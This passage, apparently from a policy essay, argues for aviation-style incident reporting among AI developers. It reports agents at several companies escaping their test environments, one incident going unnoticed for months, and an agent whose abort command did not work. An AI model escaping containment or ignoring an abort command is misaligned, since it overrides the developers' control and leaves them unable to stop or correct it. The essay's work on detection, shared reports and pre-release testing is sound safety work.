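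AI developers are closer to the position of the airlines in 1974. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported that agents had escaped their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). If the first company to notice had promptly told the others, they might have checked their internet connections and searched their logs.

Companies can report failures quickly only if they detect them quickly. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, so no reporting rule could have made it warn anyone in the spring. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but an AI developer has to search billions of runs for one, and a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to search very hard. Protecting companies from penalties would help, as it does in aviation, if the protection covered only those that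 report promptly and had not been reckless.

Commercial secrecy is a greater obstacle than in aviation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, and rivals could learn a lot from such evidence. An incident report can usually leave out details that would help rivals. Another developer needs to know that the agent had an open connection, an impossible task and an abort command that did not work, but not how the company trained the model.

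The companies would also need to describe incidents in the same way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can verify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A common incident form would be easier to start with. It could record the agent's task, permissions and tools, what it did, how long the developer took to notice, and how many similar runs had ended safely, so that outsiders could calculate an incident rate.

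Shared reports cannot prevent the first failure of a given kind, and a vague warning may not prevent a repeat. Amazon had full details of its drone's cable strike in Waco, yet another of its drones hit a cable a year later. Reports are most useful when developers turn them into tests. If a report includes enough detail to rebuild the situation, other developers can run their agents through it hundreds of times before release and count how often the agents stop.
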